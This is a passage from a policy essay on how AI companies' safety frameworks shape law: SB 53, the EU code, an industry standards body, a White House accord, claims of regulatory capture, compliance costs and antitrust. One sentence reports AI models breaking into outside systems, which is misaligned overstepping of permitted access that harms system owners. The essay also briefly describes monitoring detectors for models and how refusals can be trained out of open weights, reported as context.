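No regulator seems to have announced a penalty under any of these rules by early December 2026. The RAISE Act did not yet apply, and the Commission had been able to fine these developers for only four months. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California as still making basic choices about SB 53, such as how detailed a framework should be. The state must start publishing annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports in 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether companies are obeying the law or the state has not caught the ones that break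 it.

CSIS found that all nine of the schemes it compared require developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, look for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks they find. Together, these requirements are essentially a preparedness framework. Anthropic says that voluntary policies, including its own, helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. It has an interest in taking credit, but the resemblance is too close to be a coincidence. Company frameworks probably had little influence on the AI Act itself, because EU negotiators agreed on its main terms in December 2023, when hardly any company had one.

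This is roughly what Christiano hoped for when he argued that frameworks would make regulation easier. But SB 53 mostly requires companies to keep promises they choose themselves. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could legally publish a framework saying it does almost nothing about these risks. If a company finds a substantial risk of catastrophe in a model already on sale, SB 53 does not require it to reduce that risk. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough".

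The state also has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so it depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly criticizes the law for providing "disclosure of intent" when catastrophic risks call for verified compliance. SB 53 is still better than a purely voluntary framework, because breaking a promise can now cost a company money and embarrass it in court.

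### Which promises became enforceable

A company that can be punished for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI, whether or not for this reason, have each written a second document to comply with the law and kept their original framework voluntary.

Anthropic complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published shortly before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage or loss of control by AI models. When Anthropic announced it, the company said that the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Anthropic still calls the RSP voluntary in the current version, 3.4 from July 2026, and defines "catastrophic risk" there differently from California law.

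In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that commitments like its own "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition grows. About two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause from the RSP, largely because of competition. It did so openly, which was consistent with its earlier praise, but the law did not prevent the removal. Moving the promise into the legal document might not have prevented it either, because SB 53 lets a company drop a commitment by publishing an updated framework.

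OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. It overlaps with the voluntary Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI says that some of its internal practices go beyond the law, and several of the most demanding promises appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

| Provision in the Preparedness Framework | Equivalent in the Frontier Governance Framework |
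|---|---|
| Descriptions of High and Critical abilities in biology and cybersecurity | Nearly the same, as tiers 2 and 3 |
| No release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Similar, and OpenAI still judges what is sufficient |
| Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use at High | Only general language about internal use |
| Halt to development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards | None |
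| Competitor clause | None |

The legal document is better in some ways. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, but the EU code now requires it to address "harmful manipulation". So far its approach is only exploratory and has no defined risk tiers. OpenAI also writes that it treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is what Collman and colleagues wanted companies to admit. The legal document also has no competitor clause, so OpenAI could not use a careless rival as an excuse for breaking it, though it could revise it.

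OpenAI's lawyers oversee those revisions. The company shows important ones to a board committee, and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days of making them. This is more orderly than announcing new rules in blog posts, as OpenAI did for Astra, but nobody outside the company has to agree to the revisions.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why it matters which document contains a promise. The Midas Project based its complaint on a line in the Preparedness Framework about safeguards before large-scale internal use. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published three months later, applies to internal use only "in some cases" and calls for "appropriate" safeguards. A watchdog making the same complaint about a newer model would have less to rely on.

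California might still be able to enforce parts of the voluntary policy. OpenAI refers readers of the legal document to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it makes release decisions, so the state could argue that those details are part of OpenAI's legal framework. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that ban might apply if a company lied about following a voluntary policy. No court seems to have considered either argument.

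### Why a stronger California bill failed

The clearest sign that frameworks had displaced law would be a strong bill that failed because officials thought frameworks made it unnecessary. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is the obvious candidate. Like the later SB 53, it required developers to have a safety framework, but it went much further.

SB 1047 would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits, report incidents within 72 hours, and be able to shut a model down completely. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check the identity of some customers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). According to the Future of Privacy Forum, fines could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the first fine could have been $100 million, a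 hundred times SB 53's maximum.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, publicly supported the bill (Future of Life Institute, *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations*, 2025).

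The companies' positions on the bill did not depend on whether they had a framework. OpenAI and Google, which had published frameworks, opposed the bill, as did Meta, which had not. Anthropic, which had one, came to favour the bill, and the head of xAI, which had none, also supported it. If companies had been using frameworks mainly to avoid regulation, the pattern should have been clearer, though five companies are too few to prove much.

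Newsom's reasons do not fit displacement well either, because he did not argue that the companies already had the problem under control. In his veto message, which the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 quotes in part, he wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences. He wanted rules based on better evidence about how AI was developing. He also complained that a bill aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", much like the critics' complaint about frameworks.

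The veto still delayed a law by a year, and the law that followed was weaker. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

Frameworks could have contributed to this by giving legislators an easy compromise. A politician who wants to act on AI can require what the leading companies already do, face little opposition from them, and claim a success. This resembles the model by Lutz and colleagues, in which one company's early commitment leads the regulator to set a lower standard. But companies would have fought audits and large fines even without frameworks, and legislators might have passed nothing if they had no familiar document to copy. A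 state can also start from the same document and ask for more, as Illinois legislators did when they later approved a bill with compulsory outside evaluation. On balance, the state laws seem to be better evidence that frameworks helped a modest law pass than that they stopped a strong one.

### Why there is no federal law

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by December 2026. The Trump administration's own views explain this better than frameworks do. In July 2025, its AI Action Plan called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS links this policy to the aim of winning an AI race with China. Trump has also dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*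 (2026), and that view is a reason to oppose regulation whether or not companies have frameworks.

The administration wavered in April 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, a Trump adviser, talked about a process in which future models would be "proven safe" before release. But the order that followed in June only set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models.

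Voluntary cooperation did take the place of a compulsory review here, which looks a little like displacement. Several companies already had testing agreements with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which may have made a voluntary scheme seem sufficient. But the government was still willing to use compulsion on a company that had a framework when it saw a threat to national security. The same month, it issued an export control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model.

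Later in the year, the White House considered a regulator that government and industry would run together. It had drafted an order, but the plan stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Congress was also moving slowly before the November elections. The fullest account is in Chinese, in 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

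Meta and Nvidia both have frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). But Huang publicly argued that predictions of AI destroying humanity are unscientific, not that frameworks already provide enough protection, and his reason for opposition doesn't depend on Nvidia having a framework.

Displacement is a more serious worry with the next federal law. In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws and, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), create no new regulatory bodies. If Congress passed a national version of SB 53 on those terms, a weak law based on companies' frameworks could displace Illinois's stronger one and end its compulsory evaluations. ARI adds that California can amend its law fairly quickly, while Congress can take years to update one even when most people agree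 on the change.

Anthropic's 2025 proposal for a federal law looks much like SB 53. It would require the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing serious risks, and a system card whenever they deploy a new model. It would be illegal for them to lie about following the framework or to punish employees who report violations. Anthropic wants these standards to be light and flexible because specific technical rules may soon be outdated.

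A law like this would share SB 53's main weakness, because each developer would still decide how to assess and reduce its own risks. CSIS also notes that Anthropic's proposal was the only one of the nine schemes without security measures. In its current RSP, Anthropic goes further, saying that the best approach is probably for third parties to judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate.

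### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

With the government's plan stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began to set up their own regulator, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July 2026 that the United States create a body like FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, to test the most powerful models before release. Industry would provide most of the money.

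Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight of the body but went ahead without it after the draft order got too little support inside the administration. According to 李, the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also clarify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises, which could make frameworks less vague. As of September, the organisers had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself, since the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing.

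The Authority would also decide which models need assessment. Its founders did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open-weight models at first, but could add them later if their models became capable enough. The organisers were considering Christiano and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, among others, as scientific advisers, but had not yet approached everyone. Barnes would have a conflict of interest if she advised the Authority and METR wanted its accreditation.

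Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest competitors writing them. 李 also quotes someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' existing industry group, and doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. This person thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new body.

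Unlike FINRA, the Authority would have no law requiring companies to join and no government supervisor, and its founders had not said how it would enforce its standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the founders hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December, no launch had been reported.

The companies turned to self-regulation after the federal plan failed, so the Authority cannot have caused that failure, but it could make the next attempt less likely to succeed. If the Authority starts work and nothing terrible happens for a year, opponents of a law will have a much better argument than they have now.

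### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after the news about the Authority, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

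The accord creates no legal duties and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord includes outside evaluation, a safeguard that industry opposition had helped to remove from New York's bill, but only as an unenforceable promise, and each company chooses its own auditor.

The accord is the best evidence for displacement so far. Several AI companies had just disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, and a government might be expected to legislate after such failures. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start".

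But an administration that had opposed new rules for more than a year would probably not have proposed a strict law in September even if the companies had refused to sign. The accord also includes a statement that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. The accord probably did the public little harm in 2026, but it could do more if a later government or Congress that was less opposed to regulation treated it as proof that the problem was solved.

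### Companies that ask for regulation

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for binding rules, which is some evidence that they did not write their frameworks to prevent such rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and pointed out at the time that companies would face fines for breaking their commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked governments to make every frontier developer accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic was doing voluntarily. OpenAI supported licences for powerful models in 2023, and in September 2026 Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards.

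Critics reply that a company can sincerely want a law and still want to write it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the *New Republic*, Timothy Noah (2026) argues that Trump is foolish to think no regulation is needed, but that the solution should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. He describes the problem as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of this.

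The companies' records partly support the critics. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023 but opposed SB 1047 the next year. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, so its support required little sacrifice. Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047 is better evidence of sincerity, because that bill would have exposed it to much larger fines.

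People also move between the companies and the groups that shape the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of the expert report that preceded SB 53, now works at Anthropic. He also helped to write *Trust but Verify*, whose advisers included Dean Ball, now at OpenAI. This doesn't show that either of them favoured a future employer, and governments need advice from people who understand the technology. But if the companies and the experts agree on what is practical, the law can come to resemble a framework without much lobbying.

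Frameworks can also give people who want a stricter law something to argue against. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, argues that a few powerful developers write their own standards with almost no oversight. Under the proposal, government agencies would define levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires, and independent examiners would be placed inside the companies. The proposal keeps the basic design of the early frameworks, in which more dangerous models need stronger safeguards, but takes the decisions away from the companies.

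## Compliance costs, smaller developers and competition

A start-up can ignore Anthropic's RSP, and Anthropic's competitors benefit if the safeguards slow the company down or make its models more expensive. So there is little reason to think a voluntary framework by itself keeps small companies out of the market. The RSP might help Anthropic win some cautious customers, as a better model would.

Small companies have more to fear once a framework is required, whether by a legislature, a bank choosing an AI supplier, or an industry body such as the planned Standards Authority. They then have to meet standards that their largest competitors first wrote for themselves, and some of the costs will be as high for a small company as for a large one.

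California's SB 53 shows how a voluntary practice can become a requirement. In the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators note that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice" and conclude that reporting should be mandatory. The law then requires each large developer to explain how its framework incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If the leading companies agree on an expensive new safeguard, the other large developers will have to say what they are doing about it, even if legislators pass no new law. This pressure is mild because a company only has to describe its approach, but it comes from the largest companies.

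### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

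Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. That doesn't answer the charge, because a company can agree with a government about most things and still want a rule that hurts its competitors.

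Dario Amodei gave a better answer in August 2026, when the argument started again. Kahn (2026) reports both sides in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* Sacks said Anthropic was using fear to get strict rules that only it could easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models. He compared a federal AI regulator to the DMV, the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He thought such a regulator would leave models waiting for approval and put the United States behind China.

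Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the amount of computing power it needs.

SB 53 mostly supports his view, because it requires very little of start-ups. But the leading companies could still gain an advantage even with start-ups exempt. Medium-sized companies may have the most to lose, since they are too big for the exemption but much smaller than Anthropic or Google.

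Exemptions can't settle another disagreement between Sacks and Amodei. Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks himself considers it "too powerful to centralize". Someone who mainly fears that criminals will misuse AI will accept fewer developers if those developers are careful, but someone who mainly fears a few companies gaining enormous power won't, even if compliance is cheap.

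Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also attacked the leading companies in September 2026. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) quotes him calling what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and warning of an "oligopoly" that controls policy jointly with the government. He objected especially to people close to the two companies paying outside groups to campaign for stricter rules. His complaint is about who has influence in Washington, and it could be right even if the rules cost start-ups nothing.

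Both sides of this dispute have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI could gain from rules that slow their competitors. Venture capitalists like Sacks invest in start-ups, which could lose from the same rules. Aidan Gomez, who called the leading companies a "cartel", runs Cohere, which came last in SaferAI's ranking of frameworks and so might have the most work to do under a strict standard. Lonsdale invests in Anthropic and would presumably profit if it faced less competition, which makes his criticism a little more credible. But his investment firm, 8VC, also backs other technology companies that may want a wide choice of AI suppliers.

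### What the safeguards cost

The companies have published very few figures for what they spend on their frameworks. The paperwork seems cheap by their standards, while some of the safeguards are expensive.

The official estimate for SB 53 covers the state's costs. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reports that California's Department of Justice expected to need about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly for eight staff to review incidents, investigate companies and enforce the law. The bill's sponsors told legislators that its demands on large companies were minimal compared with what those companies already did voluntarily. Sponsors have a reason to play down a bill's burden, but the law's requirements do closely resemble the existing frameworks.

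Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a company needs eight people to write its framework, reports and risk summaries, and pays each of them $400,000, the salary that Karpf saw Anthropic advertise for entry-level jobs. Those staff would cost $3.2 million a year. The bill's sponsors said the companies it covers spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on training their most advanced models. The staff would cost 1.6% as much as a $200 million training run, so a company that can afford the run can also afford to hire them.

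An outside assessment need not cost much more. METR's first long assessment inside Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. At the same salary, that would cost a little over $200,000. That figure excludes computing, the time of the Anthropic staff METR interviewed, and laboratory trials, which are much slower and harder to run than a review of internal data.

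Monitoring costs far more. OpenAI estimated its overhead at 20% of the inference computing being monitored, meaning the computing used to run a model rather than to adjust it during training. Some reports made the figure sound larger. For example, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described it as dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to policing other models. But if a company spends $100 million on computing and monitors $40 million of it, the monitoring adds $8 million, or 8% of the original bill. OpenAI also says the overhead varies a lot between workloads. This is probably because the detectors that use the least computing run all the time, while the investigators that use more look only at activity the detectors flag.

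The 20% also scales with use, unlike the fixed cost of the $20 million safety programme in the earlier example. A company that runs its models a tenth as much needs roughly a tenth as much computing to monitor them, so the largest safeguard cost for which OpenAI has given a figure may take up a similar share of the computing budget at small and large companies. Building and staffing the monitoring system is closer to a fixed cost, because a company has to design the detectors and keep people available to respond within 30 minutes, however few alerts there are.

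A large company can still bear a proportional cost more easily. According to eWeek, OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass its monitoring costs directly on to customers. If OpenAI accepts a lower profit to pay for safeguards, a smaller competitor with the same safeguards has to do the same or charge more than OpenAI.

Delay may cost more than any of these. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then had to check each kind of work before restarting it. OpenAI could afford the pause because it had other models to sell. A start-up with one model and six months' funding might not survive a long pause, even if the safeguards were cheap.

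### Which companies the laws cover

Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Federation of American Scientists thought a company should have a framework at this same level. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a giant company can't avoid the law by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary.

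Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework and follow it. Frontier developers with less revenue must publish a short report on each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report serious safety incidents and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk.

The table shows how this works for three companies that have trained a model above the computing line. The first two are invented, and the third is Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. The last column uses the $3.2 million estimate for an eight-person team.

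| Company | Annual revenue | Must publish a framework? | Cost of the team as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $100 million | No | None required (it would be 3.2%) |
| Medium-sized developer | $510 million | Yes | 0.6% |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | Yes | 0.005% |

The medium-sized company pays over a hundred times as much as Anthropic as a share of revenue, which is the pattern critics worry about. But a cost of 0.6% of revenue is unlikely to put it out of business. It would also have little reason to stay below the threshold, because growing from $490 million to $510 million would add $20 million in revenue and $3.2 million in costs. If the real cost were ten times higher, the company would lose money by crossing the threshold, at least for a year or two.

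The penalties also fall harder on the medium-sized company. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about 17 hours of that company's revenue and about eight minutes of Anthropic's.

New York's RAISE Act is also meant for large frontier developers, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted while both were still bills. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model is risky enough for its strictest duties if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and it sets no minimum revenue for these duties. The Act calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply, but the maximum fine is never below €15 million, which is 15% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €100 million. A regulator would probably not fine a small company that much, but the maximum is a larger share of turnover for small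 companies than for large ones.

More companies may come under these laws as computing gets cheaper, because the threshold is a fixed number of operations. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes that keep them aimed at well-resourced companies at the frontier, but it cannot make those changes itself. The legislators also wrote that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law. A start-up that plans to be at the frontier in five years therefore cannot count on today's exemption.

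The lobbying over SB 53 is evidence against the idea that it gave large companies a big advantage over their rivals. Its opponents included TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, trade groups whose members include some of the largest technology companies. Its supporters included Elicit, a small AI company. This does not prove that SB 53 is harmless to competition, because large companies may have opposed it out of fear that stricter laws would follow.

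### Why open-weight developers have a separate problem

Most of the safeguards in preparedness frameworks work only if the developer runs the model. OpenAI's monitors start with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it writes, and Anthropic's classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers. Once people can download a model, they can run it without these safeguards. The developer can't suspend their accounts, and it can't get the model back if it later discovers a danger.

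An open-weight developer can build some protection into the model itself by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. But people who have the weights can often remove the refusals with further training, for far less than it cost to make the model. Leaving out the material is harder to undo, though someone with the right documents could try to put the knowledge back.

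More money does not solve this problem for a company that wants to publish its model's weights. Suppose two companies each have a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon. One keeps its weights private, adds filters and sells access. The other wants to publish its weights, but no filter it could buy would still work after a hostile user downloaded the model. Under a rule like the one OpenAI applies at High, the second company, whether it was Meta or a start-up, would have to keep the weights private or show that the model stayed safe after other people had altered it.

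SB 53 treats publishing a model's weights as deploying it, so a large developer must publish the same report as for any other release. The law's security provisions cover only unreleased weights. A small company that downloads a frontier model and adapts it does not seem to become a frontier developer, because it has not used 10^26 operations itself. This protects small companies that build on other people's models, but it can also leave an altered, more dangerous copy with someone who has no duties under the law.

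Sacks's warning about open models is therefore stronger than his warning about compliance costs. Many small companies use open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. A rule that stops developers from publishing models above a capability threshold would deprive these companies of the best free models, even if it exempted them from all paperwork. Companies that sell access to closed models would gain customers.

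Amodei says he favours rules that leave room for open-weight models and also address their particular risks. A single rule probably could not fully do both for a model that would help people make weapons, but it could leave less dangerous open models alone. The threshold therefore matters a great deal, and closed-model companies have an interest in setting it low.

Open models also only partly solve the problem of concentration. Amodei points out that people still need a lot of computing power to run them. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law article by scholars who worry about corporate power, likewise concludes that open-source development may be only an imperfect substitute for other kinds of competition. The article also argues that regulation can help companies that build products on top of AI models. People who oppose concentration can therefore still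 support regulation.

Open models also limit what the frameworks of closed-model companies can achieve. If someone publishes an unprotected model six months after OpenAI releases an equally capable one with safeguards, those safeguards protect the public for six months. This may be valuable if people use the time to fix their software, but it is much less protection than a reader of the framework might expect. Such a release could also give OpenAI a reason to use its competitor clause.

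### The antitrust exemption

Small companies worry mostly about what safety rules would make them do. American antitrust law raises a separate issue because it limits what large companies may do together. Each framework covers only one company, and Anthropic has said that it cannot bear the cost of some safeguards alone. A joint slowdown would solve that problem, but an agreement among competitors to hold back their products looks much like the agreements that antitrust law exists to prevent.

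A Lawfare article describes why companies might want such an agreement. Each frontier developer may think it is more careful than the others and should therefore keep going. The article cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all of them to pause, as an example of how little such appeals achieve.

In September 2026, Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown and for an antitrust exemption that would let competitors coordinate it. Within days, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, responded that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He did not name Anthropic, and he said he was giving a personal opinion. The administration he serves in had already opposed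 most new AI rules, and it later described the companies' request as digging a moat, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Ferguson is right that the combination is more worrying than either request alone. When competitors agree to hold back, a newcomer can normally offer something better, but if regulation keeps newcomers out, the agreement can last. However, people who sincerely wanted a slowdown for safety would have to ask for the same combination, because a slowdown achieves little if a newcomer can race ahead. We can therefore infer little about the companies' motives from the request, and it matters more who would supervise the agreement and when it would end.

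Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the *Washington Monthly*'s series on monopolies. Unlike Sacks, they hope for stronger government leadership, and they propose a way to organise safety talks between companies until it arrives. Critics who want less regulation and critics who want more have therefore both opposed the exemption.

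Less ambitious kinds of cooperation are easier to defend. Two companies can warn each other about a new jailbreak and still compete on price, quality and speed, whereas agreeing on when to release their next models would remove much of the competition on speed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust enforcement may deter companies from testing safety jointly, sharing information and pooling resources. Another Lawfare article suggests copying the protection that American law already gives companies when they share information about cyberattacks. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July 2026 bill by Senators Banks and Schiff that would do something similar for AI companies sharing information about threats.

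The companies may not need a new law for the first kind. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a group of antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber lobbies for American business, but it says it chose people from across the political spectrum. Most of them rejected a formal exemption and said that guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states in advance whether the department would challenge a plan.

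One of the experts pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that restricted competition. Another cited the case of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price when bidding for work. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. AI companies that agreed to slow down would risk making a very similar argument.

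Joint testing carries a real legal risk. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The accusation doesn't prove that they had an agreement, but a company's lawyers may now hesitate over even a useful joint test, especially since the antitrust agencies have withdrawn their 2000 general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies asked for comments on possible new guidelines in February 2026, according to a Mercatus Center submission.

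An exemption for sharing threat information would probably do little harm to competition, but a broad exemption for slowing down together could do a lot. A company should not get the broad exemption just because it states in its framework that it cannot pause alone. If the danger is serious enough to justify a joint pause, a government could order the pause itself, which would also bind companies that had not agreed to it.

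### What is known about the effect on competition

Frontier AI would have few competitors even without safety rules. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) disputes some economists' forecast that one company will dominate. Those economists reason that training a model is very expensive while answering a question is cheap, and that a company with more users collects more data to improve its models. Even if Goldstein and Salib are right, the cost of training will keep most start-ups away from the frontier long before the cost of a framework does.

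The market is still competitive in some ways. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, which argues against aggressive antitrust enforcement, notes that OpenAI leads among consumers and Anthropic seems to have an edge among businesses, although Google and Microsoft started with far more customers. OpenAI already led among consumers before it published its framework, but most of Anthropic's growth has come since it published the RSP. That growth is weak evidence against the strongest version of the entrenchment objection, because Anthropic was already well funded by then, and the objection depends on whether later entrants can grow as Anthropic did.

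Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they have to follow many rules. He accepts that large chains find the rules easier to follow, but thinks the public is better off with food safety laws. The example shows that rules and competition can exist together, but it is less helpful for judging frontier AI, where there are only a handful of companies and losing one would noticeably affect customers.

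The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives better evidence. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies they used for services such as advertising and counting visitors. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

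Unlike SB 53, the GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones. But the small suppliers lost business because their customers dropped them, perhaps thinking a well-known supplier was a safer choice under the new law. Something similar could happen in AI. A bank might insist that its AI supplier have a framework, an outside assessment and a good score on a safety index, and so reject a start-up it would otherwise have chosen, even though California exempts that start-up.

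A framework can also reduce competition without keeping anyone out. A small developer might sell itself to a larger one, or adapt someone else's model instead of training its own. In the remarks quoted here, Sacks, Lonsdale and Ferguson warned about these dangers in general terms and didn't name a developer that a safety framework had kept out of the market. Such a company would be hard to identify, because founders rarely announce that they have given up on an idea, and they usually have several reasons. For a company that wanted to train a frontier model, the most likely reason would be that it couldn't raise the hundreds of millions of dollars needed for computing.
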